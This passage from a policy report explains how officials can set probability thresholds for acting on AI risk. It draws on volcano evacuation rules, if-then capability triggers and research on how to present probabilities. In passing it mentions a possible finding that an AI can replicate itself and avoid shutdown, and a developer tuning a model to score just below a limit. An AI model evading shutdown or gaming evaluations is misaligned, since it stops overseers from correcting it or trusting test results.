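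The first event is defined precisely enough that people could judge whether it had happened. For example, it would count if AI systems in one country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

Each question had only about five experts, and one person's strong opinion raised the score of the first event. The experts' drop in the last row may be noise.

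An indicator that would multiply an estimate by 13 must be unlikely, because otherwise the original estimate would already have been higher. Suppose a superforecaster gives such an indicator a 2% chance of occurring by the end of 2030. If it doesn't occur, the estimate falls only from 0.25% to about 0.19%. Officials should therefore expect most years to pass without a dramatic indicator, and shouldn't take much comfort when they do.

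No single indicator is likely to end the dispute. One of the best indicators from the institute's later project was whether METR or a similar group will find by 2030 that an AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Faster near-term economic growth is much easier to track, but it would hardly change either side's view.

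### Where break-even reasoning fails

Break-even probabilities stop helping when they become too small to judge. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, a loss of about $10 quadrillion at $1.3 million per life. A $1 billion measure that averts a fifth of that loss breaks even if the annual chance of extinction is about one in 2 million. The superforecasters' median of 0.0001% by 2030 is about one in 8 million a year, so the measure falls short by a factor of about four. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, and members of the public changed their answers by far more than that when the question switched from percentages to odds.

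If the loss has no limit, the break-even probability is zero and any measure that might prevent the loss is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Some people do consider the loss from extinction unlimited, because it would prevent all future lives. But officials can't choose between measures using a rule that justifies all of them, including both halting AI and racing to build it if each had some chance of preventing extinction. They can set a limit on the loss, such as the value of the lives of everyone alive today, and check whether a higher limit would change the decision.

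Measures can also create risks. Suppose strict rules would avert a fifth of the annual risk of catastrophe but add 0.01 percentage points by moving development to less careful developers. On the experts' figure, the rules remove 0.033 points and are worth having. On the superforecasters' figure, they remove less than 0.006 points, so they raise the risk overall. Assuming a larger loss from catastrophe doesn't change this, because it multiplies both effects equally. The official has to estimate the added risk, and that estimate is as hard to score as the forecast of extinction.

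## Setting action thresholds in advance: what volcano observatories do

An action threshold is a probability or observation, fixed in advance, at which somebody takes a stated action. Volcanologists have worked on thresholds for evacuation because a city near a volcano may have only days to evacuate, and if no eruption comes, thousands of people will have lost months of income. They have also had to settle who may set the threshold, and have seen what happens when residents stop accepting it.

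### An evacuation rule for Vesuvius

Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, apply the cost-loss rule to the area around Mount Vesuvius, near Naples. Evacuating N people costs N × R, where R is the average economic loss per person. The loss that the evacuation prevents is N × E × V. Here E is the share of those people who would owe their lives to the evacuation call if the eruption came, and V is the sum society is willing to pay to save a life. N cancels out, which leaves:

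C/L = (R/V) / E

Marzocchi and Woo set R at €8,000, which is about three months of Italy's GDP per person. They based V on a programme called VesuVia, which offered families €30,000, or about €8,600 a person, to leave the red zone, the area that officials plan to evacuate before an eruption. A long-term resident has roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer works out to about €860,000 per life. They use €800,000, which makes R/V equal to 0.01.

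E comes from simulations of pyroclastic flows, which are fast-moving avalanches of hot gas and ash. A single flow would cover 10% to 20% of the area around the volcano. If E is 0.10, the threshold is 0.01/0.10, so officials should evacuate when the probability of the eruption exceeds 10%.

The 10% threshold is sensitive to its inputs. If a flow covered 20% of the area, the threshold would be 5%. The 1% chance of dying is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and doubling or halving it would double or halve the threshold. Changes of this size could put the threshold anywhere from about 2.5% to 20%. Marzocchi and Woo say that Italy's civil protection authorities may need to revise many of the inputs.

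Even 20% is much lower than the confidence many scientists want before they speak. In exercises that simulated eruptions near Naples and Auckland, some volcanologists wanted to wait until the probability was reasonably high. Waiting protects scientists from blame for a false alarm, and if they miss an eruption, they can say the evidence was incomplete. But residents with a 5% chance of being in the path of a pyroclastic flow would probably prefer to leave.

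Cheaper measures have lower thresholds. While the probability is still small, officials can put emergency services on alert, requisition buses and shut down hazardous plants, so that the city is ready if they have to order an evacuation.

### Why Auckland's thresholds are lower

Auckland, a city of 1.6 million, stands on a field of small volcanoes, and the next eruption could happen almost anywhere in that field. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (Wild, Bebbington and colleagues, 2023) applied the same formula to Auckland and got four thresholds between 0.3% and 2%. Someone comparing the two cities might conclude that Auckland should evacuate at a probability 5 to 36 times lower than Naples.

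Most of that gap arises because the probabilities refer to different events. The Vesuvius figure is the chance of an eruption, most of which would spare any given street. The Auckland figure is the chance that an eruption reaches a particular place, where the researchers assume that everyone present would die. If Vesuvius has a 10% chance of erupting and the flow covers 10% of the area, the average place has a 1% chance of being in its path. In Auckland's terms, then, the Vesuvius threshold is 1%, which falls inside Auckland's range. The other differences are smaller:

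| Step from Vesuvius to Auckland | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Vesuvius rule, as the chance of an eruption | 10% |
| Same rule, as the chance that the eruption reaches a given place | 1.0% |
| Count only the 65% of residents who would wait for an official call | 1.5% |
| Add NZ$100 a day for each evacuee who needs somewhere to stay | 2.0% |
| Value a life at NZ$4.46 million instead of NZ$1.8 million | 0.8% |
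| Expect the evacuation to last one month instead of three | 0.3% |

The higher cost of living in Auckland makes no difference, because both calculations start by dividing three months of income by 25 years of income.

The use of the 65% is questionable, because the formula leaves residents who evacuate before the call out of the benefit but includes their lost income in the cost. They would lose that income whether or not officials made the call, and excluding it would lower the threshold by about a third. The accommodation money is also disputable. Marzocchi and Woo argue that food rations or a living allowance lower the threshold, because they reduce what evacuees lose. Wild and colleagues add such support to the cost, which raises the threshold by a third. Their approach is better for measuring the cost to society as a whole, since somebody has to provide the rooms.

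Very low thresholds can also expose faults in the forecasting model. An earlier version of the Auckland method always gave half the weight to a map on which every part of the field was equally likely to erupt, however clearly the earthquakes pointed to one spot. Once the chance of an eruption somewhere in the field passed about 31%, the chance at every location exceeded a threshold of 1.4%, and officials following the rule would have evacuated the whole field. Wild and colleagues used a simulated 15-day crisis to test a version that shifts weight from the map to the earthquakes as unrest grows. They think the method needs more work before anyone relies on it in a real crisis.

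An AI official who borrows a threshold from another agency should also check which event it was set for. The chance that an AI-run attack will shut down at least one hospital in the country may be a hundred times the chance that it will shut down a particular hospital, so a threshold set for the national event would be far too high for a single hospital.

### Who sets the threshold

The formula also shows which inputs require scientific expertise. The probability of an eruption is a scientific estimate, while the value of a life and the amount of disruption people should bear for safety are political choices. E is a mixture, because it depends on how far a flow would travel and how well the evacuation would go.

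Under this division of labour, scientists supply the probability and officials set the threshold. Officials can debate and publish the threshold in quiet times, before anyone knows whom it will inconvenience. Scientists no longer have a reason to raise or lower their probability to get the decision they think is right. Murphy would have called a forecast adjusted in that way inconsistent.

Countries apply the division unevenly. In Italy, the national civil protection department formally decides the alert level after hearing from the observatories. In Indonesia, volcanologists increasingly recommend evacuations themselves. In Japan, the meteorological agency sets an alert level that specifies which areas are dangerous and how far people should evacuate.

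Some researchers think scientists and officials should settle such decisions together, because neither side fully understands the other's uncertainties. They are right that officials need practice with probabilities long before a crisis, but officials can get it from exercises and regular briefings, without asking scientists to decide how much a town's income is worth.

### What an alert level commits people to do

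Most observatories publish alert levels instead of probabilities. There is no international standard for these levels apart from the colours used in aviation, according to the World Organization of Volcano Observatories' *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*. The United States uses four terms for people on the ground: Normal, Advisory, Watch and Warning. The US Geological Survey issues a Watch for heightened unrest with an uncertain timeframe, or for an eruption that poses limited hazards.

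The aviation code began with a near-disaster. In December 1989, a Boeing 747 flew into ash from Alaska's Redoubt volcano, lost power in all four engines and fell more than 12,000 feet before they restarted. Guffanti and Miller (2013), in *A volcanic activity alert-level system for aviation*, describe the colour code that the Alaska Volcano Observatory introduced two months later, and how Alaskan agencies respond to it:

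| Code | State of the volcano | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Normal | Routine monitoring |
| Yellow | Unrest above the usual level | Observatory watches more closely; no fixed duty for airlines |
| Orange | Eruption more likely, or under way with little or no ash | Weather agency checks satellite images more often; aviation authority issues a notice to pilots; airlines can add fuel or arrange alternative airports |
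| Red | Eruption with significant ash imminent or under way | Observatory works around the clock; airlines reroute or cancel flights |

Orange covers both a likely eruption and a minor one in progress because both need to be watched equally closely. Users decide for themselves how to respond to each colour. For example, an airline with no routes near an Orange volcano can ignore the alert.

A 1997 version of the colour code attached time limits to the colours: an eruption within weeks for Yellow, within a few days for Orange and within 24 hours for Red. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, left these out of the worldwide standard because volcanoes behave too differently. Guffanti and Miller think leaving them out made the code easier to apply. It also made the code impossible to score as a forecast, because a colour has no probability or date that can be checked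 against what happens.

From 2002 to 2011, the Alaskan observatory raised the code for 13 volcanoes, of which 8 erupted. At least one volcano was at Yellow on 67% of days, and at Orange or Red on 12%. Yellow was therefore a poor guide to whether an eruption was coming. The observatory also missed some eruptions, such as Okmok's in 2008, when it did not detect the warning signs, which lasted less than five hours.

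Between 1990 and 2013, observatories in 11 countries raised the alert too late or not at all for nearly 80% of 194 eruptions. Most of these eruptions were small, and small eruptions give little warning. More than half of the alerts that the observatories raised in advance were not followed by an eruption.

Some volcanologists want observatories to stop setting alert levels. They argue that a volcano changes continuously, so moving from one level to the next serves only to trigger actions. A scientist who raises the level is therefore in effect deciding to close businesses or move people, without a mandate to do so. Definitions such as "heightened unrest" are also vague enough that economic worries can influence the choice of level. These critics want observatories to publish probabilities and officials to define the levels.

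The criticism applies strongly to levels that come with evacuation orders, as in Japan, and only weakly to the aviation code, under which each agency decides its own actions. Pilots also need a warning they can read in a second. But a level designed for one audience can mislead another. In 1992 the Alaskan observatory lowered Mount Spurr from Red to Orange when the explosion ended, three hours before ash stopped falling on Anchorage. The change was right for pilots but confused the city's residents.

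Aviation is moving towards probabilistic ash forecasts. According to ICAO's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Concentration Information* (2026), new forecasts give the chance that ash will exceed each of four concentrations, from 0.2 to 10 milligrams per cubic metre, in each block of airspace over the next 24 hours. Airlines with their regulator's approval can choose routes based on how much ash their engines tolerate. Two of the nine ash advisory centres, in London and Toulouse, started the service in November 2025, and the others were due to follow a year later.

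This is the cost-loss model with a separate threshold for each user. The regulator's approval protects passengers, whose losses an airline might undercount. The Met Office's *Clearing the air* (2025) estimates that a repeat of the 2010 Icelandic eruption, which closed much of Europe's airspace, would now cause half as much disruption. This is the forecast provider's own projection, and it can't be tested until there is another large eruption.

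### Tungurahua, 1999

Ecuador's Tungurahua volcano became active in September 1999 after more than 80 years of quiet. Primicias' *Juive Grande se levanta de las cenizas tras ser sepultada* reports that the presidency declared an orange alert on 16 October, and that more than 25,000 people had to leave. *Volcanic Hazard or Economic Destitution* (2003) reports that they included the whole population of Baños, a tourist town of some 16,000. Ash, mudflows and landslides damaged parts of the danger zone, but there was no cataclysmic eruption and Baños escaped most direct effects.

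Soldiers kept the residents out. *Residents return to volcano town* (BBC News, 2000) reports that about 300 people tried to force their way past the roadblocks in November and turned back after police threw tear gas grenades. On 5 January, soldiers opened fire on about 80 residents armed with shovels and rocks, and one woman died. The next day, about 3,000 people went home under an agreement with the provincial governor that they returned at their own risk.

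Residents blamed the volcanologists, although the volcanologists had not ordered the evacuation. Formally separating the roles does not protect scientists if the public never learns who decided. Marzocchi and Woo defend the volcanologists for preferring an early alert even if it hurt their credibility somewhat.

The evacuation wasn't necessarily a mistake just because quiet months followed. If officials always evacuated at a probability of exactly 10%, nine evacuations in ten would turn out to be unnecessary even though the rule was right. Tungurahua's largest eruption since 1918 came in August 2006. By then the scientists had spent years giving radio interviews and recruiting local farmers as observers, and the people of Baños left willingly.

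The assumed length of the evacuation is easier to criticise. After four months of activity, ReliefWeb's *Update Ecuador/Tungurahua volcano menace* reported an estimate that the situation could last two years. With the Vesuvius figures, two years away from home would cost each person €64,000 and raise the threshold from 10% to 80%, a probability few volcanologists would ever give.

Officials can avoid this trap by deciding each month whether to extend the evacuation. Each extra month costs about €2,700 a person, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a dangerous eruption that month is above 3.3%. Below that, people should go home. If the authorities had announced such a rule in October 1999, residents would have known what had to change before they could return. The scientists would also have had to give a monthly probability that everyone could check.

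### Triggers for AI

Sarma and colleagues recommended that planners attach triggers to their scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that leading AI developers have already adopted voluntarily, called "if-then commitments". The company names a dangerous capability in advance and states which safeguards it will put in place if a model has it. The company's test results trigger the safeguards, so nobody needs to predict when a model will have the capability.

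A tripwire comes too late if the safeguards take a long time to build. Suppose safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics take a year and $200 million to build, and are worth up to $12 billion a year once AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. If that capability arrives at some point in the next 12 months, a developer who starts today will have the safeguards about six months sooner, on average, than one who waits to observe it. Those six months are worth about $6 billion. Starting now is therefore worthwhile for society if the chance that the capability arrives within the year exceeds $200 million divided by $6 billion, or about 3%.

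At least one company has acted on a forecast. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Like moving a volcano to Orange before any ash appears, this was meant to leave time to prepare.

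A trigger that depends on expectation needs a stated probability. One executive may "expect" an event at 30% and another only at 80%, and the 3% above would not ordinarily count as expecting it. If a company published its probability and the level that triggers action, others could also score its forecasts over time.

#### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Some proposals for governing advanced AI base the limit on risk, for example a maximum annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Company commitments usually base it on what a model can do. Officials care about risk, but no test can directly measure a risk of 0.02%. Capabilities are easier to test, but the choice of capability is arbitrary until somebody estimates how much risk it adds.

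Officials can use the two together by working backwards from the break-even risk to the level of AI capability that would produce it. For society, spending $200 million a year on biological safeguards breaks even at a risk of about 0.02%. The median expert put the annual risk 0.95 percentage points higher if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. If the added risk grows in proportion to the number of people enabled, it reaches 0.02 points when about 1% of non-experts can make influenza, so a developer who waits until half of them can would be acting far too late.

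A trial could hardly detect a change of 1%. Among the 77 novices who used language models in the Active Site trial, it would amount to less than one extra success. For harms this large, the capability that justifies a safeguard may be too small to measure, so officials would have to rely on forecasts or act before either kind of evidence is available.

Government thresholds can be badly set too. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than one in 100,000 a year. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2030 is equivalent to about one in 100,000 a year, and the AI experts' estimate is about 40 times higher. Whether the risk qualifies therefore depends on which group the assessors believe. A fixed floor also ignores severity. If a catastrophe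 threatens a tenth of humanity, a $1 billion measure that averts a fifth of the loss is worth buying even when the probability is half the floor.

Mengesha and colleagues prefer to avoid likelihoods and instead rate the capabilities a government needs, such as shutting down a model or coordinating with other countries, across many scenarios. In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, so a government could start on those before agreeing on any threshold. The evidence is thin because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and did the rating itself. A government can use this approach to decide what to prepare, but it still needs a threshold to decide when to use an expensive power.

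#### A trigger with an owner and an end

A usable trigger states the probability, the person who acts, the action and the condition for stopping. The table applies the thresholds from the cost-loss example, in which an AI incident costs $20 million, to monthly forecasts for one sector of the economy:

| Forecast chance of an incident next month | Who acts | Action | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
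| Above 5% | Companies in the sector | Report faults to the regulator | First monthly forecast below 5% |
| Above 10% | Inspectorate | Extra inspections | First monthly forecast below 10% |
| Above 50% | Minister | Halt deployment | After one month, unless the minister renews it |

Forecasts near a threshold will cross it repeatedly. The Alaskan observatory changed Redoubt's code 13 times between November 2008 and September 2009, and twice lowered it to Yellow in the two weeks before the explosions began. Pilots cope with this because they are used to changing weather. Hospitals could not switch an AI system off and on every month, so a measure that is expensive to start should have a lower probability threshold for ending it than for starting it.

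### How AI differs from a volcano

Rising magma usually causes earthquakes and releases gas, and volcanologists have decades of records showing what tends to follow. For AI, model tests and incident reports provide some signals, but nobody yet has a record of which ones come before serious harm. Forecasters can still estimate the probability of harm, but officials should expect that estimate to be less reliable than an eruption forecast for a well-monitored volcano.

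The Alaska Volcano Observatory lists volcanoes without ground instruments as "Unassigned" rather than Green, because it cannot tell whether they are quiet. A regulator should do the same with an AI model that nobody outside the company has tested, instead of treating the absence of warnings as a sign of safety.

An observatory also runs its own instruments and earns nothing from the volcano, whereas an AI developer holds most of the data about its models, chooses the threshold and pays for the safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues note that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Even an honest company would set its threshold too high, because it bears only part of the loss. In the earlier example, a company that bears 1% of the loss from an epidemic has a break-even probability of 2%, a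 hundred times society's. Under the volcanologists' division of labour, outside evaluators with full access to the models would estimate the risk, and a government would set the threshold. The government would also need legal power to act on it, which few governments have.

Unlike volcanoes, people react to published thresholds. A developer can adjust a model until it scores just below the limit, and criminals can switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Forecasters also give a lower probability when they expect inspections, so both triggers and break-even calculations need forecasts that assume no new action.

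Evacuees can go home, but some decisions about AI are permanent. A company can still publish a model's weights after a delay, but it cannot recall them once they are out. Officials should therefore be readier to act before a release than the simple cost-loss rule suggests. Protective measures can be hard to undo too, because laws are slow to repeal, a halted project may lose its researchers, and a less scrupulous rival may take the lead. A three-month delay that lapses unless a regulator renews it is, like an evacuation, much easier to reverse than a permanent ban, so officials can justify it at a much lower probability of harm.

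## Writing the brief: numbers, words and pictures

An official who inspects AI systems whenever the chance of an incident exceeds 10% cannot act on a brief that calls the chance "unlikely", because people use that word for both 5% and 30%. Giving the number would fix this, but many forecasters hesitate to do so, often because they doubt that people without statistical training can use it.

### Whether probabilities improve decisions

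In the summer of 2004, 51 students at Pennsylvania State University played a game in which each ran a road-salting company. Salting cost 1,000 tokens a night. If a player didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, the city charged a penalty that ranged from 2,000 tokens on Saturdays to 10,000 on Wednesdays. This is the cost-loss problem with a threshold that changes every night and ranges from 10% on Wednesdays to 50% on Saturdays.

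In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006), every player saw a single forecast temperature and knew that such forecasts were off by about 2°F on average. One group saw nothing more, a second also saw how large the error was likely to be that night, and a third saw both the likely error and the probability of freezing.

The players who knew each night's likely error made more profitable and less risky decisions than those who didn't. Also telling players the probability of freezing brought no statistically significant further gain, but with only 15 to 19 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. The advantage of knowing the likely error was clearest in the first of the three 30-night games, which had the most nights close enough to freezing for the extra information to change the best choice.

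Like the students, a police force planning for cybercrime losses can use a range to work out its own chances. But an attack on a hospital either happens or doesn't, so the brief has to state the probability.

The UK Met Office's Weather Game tested a much larger and more varied group, with 8,220 people finishing it. Players helped an ice-cream seller decide when and where to work. In the rain questions, they picked the three shifts out of four that were least likely to be wet, then said how sure they were that it would rain, from 0% to 100%. Each player was randomly assigned one of nine rain formats, which included a weather symbol alone, a rating of low, medium or high, a bar and a percentage. The scoring rewarded honest probabilities. A player who said 80% gained 21 points if it rained and lost 39 if it didn't.

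Players who saw a percentage chose the right shifts most often. Ratings worked less well because "medium" covered 30% to 60%, so players couldn't tell a 40% shift from a 50% one. When the weather symbol alone was enough to answer a question, adding a percentage did not confuse players. Of the players who saw only the percentage, 69% of those with GCSEs (exams that English pupils take at about 16) answered all four rain questions correctly, compared with 86% of graduates. Stephens and colleagues conclude that worries about less educated readers are exaggerated. Their sample was better educated than the wider internet audience, but it included nearly 500 people with no formal qualifications.

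The closest evidence from people at work, rather than from experiments with students and games, comes from the German weather service. It gave emergency managers, such as staff in fire brigade control rooms, a website with probabilities for wind, rain and thunderstorms. Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts*, tracked how the managers used it during two severe storms in October 2017. Managers began checking the probabilities about 24 hours before one of the storms, when the service had not yet issued its first notice. In a survey of 100 users, 57% found the probabilities useful while an event was still uncertain, and 88% wanted to keep them. So professionals will consult probabilities under pressure, although the researchers did not test whether the managers made better decisions as a result.

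### Why forecasters withhold probabilities

Even services that calculate probabilities often express them in words. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) cites a study of the US National Weather Service's tweets, in which 99.9% of the probability forecasts used words.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* lists several reasons why experts avoid expressing uncertainty in numbers. Some think a number implies more precision than their evidence supports. Others expect readers to misunderstand it, assume that readers already know how uncertain the matter is, or fear criticism for admitting doubt. Some have never learned how to express their uncertainty as a number. Mandel and Irwin, like Tetlock, suggest that some experts stay vague to avoid being proved wrong. They also note that people tend to prefer giving forecasts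 in words but receiving them in numbers.

When a forecast leaves out the probability, some readers make up their own. In the Weather Game, 43% of players who saw only a sun symbol still thought there was some chance of rain.

Intelligence agencies mostly object to numerical probabilities on the grounds of false precision. A 2015 memo from the US Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts that it did not condone percentages in its reports. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested 407 national security professionals and found that those who read numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information, the opposite of what the false precision argument predicts.

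That is good evidence against the agency's argument because the participants were real officials, though their decisions were hypothetical. Still, numbers may not always lead to better choices. If they make an official more cautious about proposals, the official may delay an AI safeguard.

Friedman and colleagues found that professionals who estimated probabilities as numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, especially if their judgment was poor to begin with. But a larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), found that officials were about equally overconfident in words and in numbers. It analyses more than 60,000 quick estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they thought 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, and those they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Two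 minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

An adviser's instinctive estimate of 10% is a poor input to a cost-loss calculation, because events given that estimate may happen a third of the time. The probability in a brief should come from a forecaster whose track record has been checked.

### How readers misread words

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

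A similar misunderstanding affected the American plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) quotes an account of General Gray, who was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. He thought that people's misreading of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's word "fair" was one of the project's key misunderstandings.

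The severity of an event also affects how likely people think it is. One Weather Game question compared a 90% chance of drizzle with a 70% chance of heavy showers. Many players, particularly those who weren't shown percentages, thought the heavy showers were likelier. Something similar probably happened in October 2005, when public health experts and technology experts prepared for a meeting on avian flu. The health experts generally put the chance that the virus would spread efficiently between people within three years at about 10%. The technology experts gave higher figures, possibly because they had noticed the health experts' alarm and assumed the probability must be high. But the expected death rate was 15% of those infected, so even a 10% chance was alarming. AI catastrophes are even more frightening, so a brief that describes one vividly without giving its probability may lead policymakers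 to overestimate how likely it is.

Readers can also understand the number but misunderstand the event. Many people take a 30% chance of rain to mean rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. In one American survey that Stephens and colleagues cite, only about 19% of people understood such a forecast correctly. "A 30% chance of AI incidents in hospitals" could likewise be read to mean incidents in 30% of hospitals, so the writer should say "in at least one hospital".

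### Fixed scales

One remedy for vague words is to assign each a range of probabilities. Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a "probability yardstick" in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story, and British intelligence analysts now share an updated version. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), a UK government publication, lists its seven terms, from "remote chance" (up to about 5%) to "almost certain" (about 95% and above). American analysts use seven terms from the directive ICD 203, NATO has five, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own set.

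The same probability gets a different name on different scales:

| Scale | A 15% chance | A 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2010 | Improbable or unlikely | Realistic possibility |
| UK, 2025 | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| US intelligence (ICD 203) | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| NATO | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| IPCC | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The 2010 terms come from a slide by Omand (2010), a former British intelligence official, in *Why don't they listen*. A minister who learned the scale in 2010 would expect a 30% chance to be called a "realistic possibility", which now means roughly 40% to 50%. Britain also belongs to NATO, where "highly unlikely" means less than 10%, compared with about 10% to 20% on the British scale. An inspectorate with a 10% threshold for action should therefore act on a British "highly unlikely" but not on a NATO one.

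All the modern scales call a 30% probability "unlikely". The word is accurate, because the event probably won't happen, but it sounds like advice to do nothing, and the inspectorate should act once the probability reaches 10%.

The scales are even less useful for grave, rare harms. The health ministry in the earlier example should buy backup systems when the chance of an attack exceeds 4%, and safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics can be worth buying when the chance is 0.02%. On the British scale, chances of 0.001% and 4.5% are both "remote", so a reader could not tell from that word whether to buy either measure.

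British analysts rate their confidence in each judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from its probability. The rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how fast the situation is changing. This practice is worth copying for AI, because a 30% forecast based on a week of discussion justifies the same action today as one based on years of incident records, but is much more likely to change.

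#### Whether fixed scales work

Readers don't reliably adopt the official meanings of probability words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public, over half of them Australian, sentences from American intelligence reports and asked for the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writer meant. With words alone, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. Adding the official range in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66%. A link to the scale, or a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, helped much less. In an earlier experiment with the IPCC's terms, readers opened the linked table only one time in eight.

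These overlap figures are somewhat harsh because they penalise people for being precise. Someone who reads "even chance" as 45% to 55%, when the official range is 40% to 60%, scores only 50%. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data with a more lenient measure and found higher agreement for every format, but the same effect of format.

Mandel and Irwin also ran their own experiment, with 1,202 people in the United States and Canada. Participants saw NATO's scale and then a forecast of whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. For those who read only words, the typical interpretation of both "likely" and "unlikely" was about 50%. More than a third of them answered almost exactly 50%, which may have been a way of saying "don't know". The table gives the share of participants whose best estimate fell within NATO's range, counting only those who had seen the full scale with its numbers:

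| What the forecast contained | Share within the official range |
|---|---|
| Word only | 40% |
| Word and numerical range | 69% |
| Numerical range only | 69% |

Adding the word to the number did not help, but it did no measurable harm. If a department's style guide requires "unlikely", the writer can put "30% (unlikely)".

Another approach is to give each word a probability range that matches how people already use it. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales this way, and people understood them better than the IPCC, American or British scales. Such scales help an organisation that refuses to print numbers, but they won't help much with rare harms, since few people have a clear idea of how a word for 0.02% should differ from one for 0.2%.

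All these tests measured whether readers recovered the number the author meant, not whether they then made a better decision, and the large tests used members of the public. One small test with professionals gives no reason to expect that they would do much better. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, studied 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, whose readings of the terms varied widely and did not fully follow the official scales. The participants were reading English as a foreign language, as many officials in international organisations do.

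### Pictures

The Dutch study also tested pictures. Participants saw a chart of 12 people with lines linking them to an insurgent group, and judged how likely each person was to be a member. The probability was shown by a word on each line, or by the line's darkness or thickness. Words worked better than thickness and about as well as darkness, but people disagreed a lot about the meaning of all three. Shading without a number is therefore open to different interpretations, just as the word "likely" is.

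Fundel and colleagues collected design rules from research on medical and financial risks, and these rules also apply to AI. Bars and lines are better than colours when readers need an exact value. A caption can explain a percentage as a frequency, such as "an incident happens in 30 out of 100 months with a forecast like this one". A probability map should not use the colours of official alert levels, because readers may mistake a 70% chance of moderate wind for a severe storm. The detail shown should be no finer than the forecast can support.

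Their advice on rare events matters most for AI. A chart should show both the usual risk and the new one. "Ten times the normal risk" sounds alarming, but the change may be from 0.01% to 0.1%. On its own, 0.1% looks negligible to a reader who doesn't know it is ten times the normal level.

Extra detail can also make a chart harder to use. One temperature chart in the Weather Game showed two ranges, one covering the middle half of the possible temperatures and one covering 90% of them. About 70% of the players who saw it could use the second range when a question required it, but it seemed to confuse people on a simpler question. For a single yes-or-no event, a brief needs at most one bar showing the probability, with a line across it at the official's threshold.

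Familiarity with a forecast's format helps readers as much as good design. Marti (2015), in *Scientific communication of uncertainty during volcanic emergencies*, notes that people use weather forecasts daily but seldom see a volcano forecast, and recommends that scientists brief officials while the volcano is quiet. An AI forecaster could send the inspectorate a short monthly forecast even when the probability is only 5%, so that officials already know the format when the probability first reaches 30%.

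### What reaches the minister

A percentage in a brief may not reach the minister. The executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a former senior adviser at the British Treasury, discussed this in a 2026 essay. He wrote that if an official puts a raw percentage in advice to a Secretary of State, the minister's private office or a senior official will probably send it back as too technical. He added that some ministers he worked with couldn't read a graph properly, and that many wouldn't know what to do with a percentage that did reach them.

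This is one insider's account, and he has a stake in the matter because the Centre runs forecasting workshops for governments. Nobody seems to have counted how often percentages disappear during clearance. But the experiments tested a different obstacle, since the students and the ice-cream players always saw the number.

He also argues that decision-makers don't care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. He thinks numbers are useful mainly because they expose disagreement, as when two people in a meeting discover that their forecasts are 40 points apart.

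An inspectorate may do the same thing whether a forecast puts the risk at 28% or 30%. A 40-point gap can be just as irrelevant, for example when one adviser says 15%, another says 55%, and both estimates are high enough to justify inspections. A writer should therefore report a disagreement when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the reader's threshold for acting, however close together they are.

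In February 2026 the Centre launched a competition to show what advice built on forecasts could look like. Its forecasters supplied probabilities and reasoning on five questions, mostly about the next 18 to 24 months. The questions covered the autonomy of future AI systems, jobs in British finance and IT, the possible collapse of an "AI bubble", autonomous weapons, and biological threats. Entrants chose one forecast and wrote advice for a named political leader on a four-page template modelled on real submissions to ministers. They explained the background, set out up to three options with their costs and risks, and recommended one. They could disagree with the forecast if they gave reasons.

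The Centre published all 29 entries. One advised on India's exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips, and another on British military doctrine for autonomous weapons. The judges had worked in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy. The format suits a reader who, the director estimates, has 15 minutes for a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The entries can serve as models, but the competition didn't compare them with advice written without forecasts, so it provides no evidence that they work better.

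### A specimen advisory

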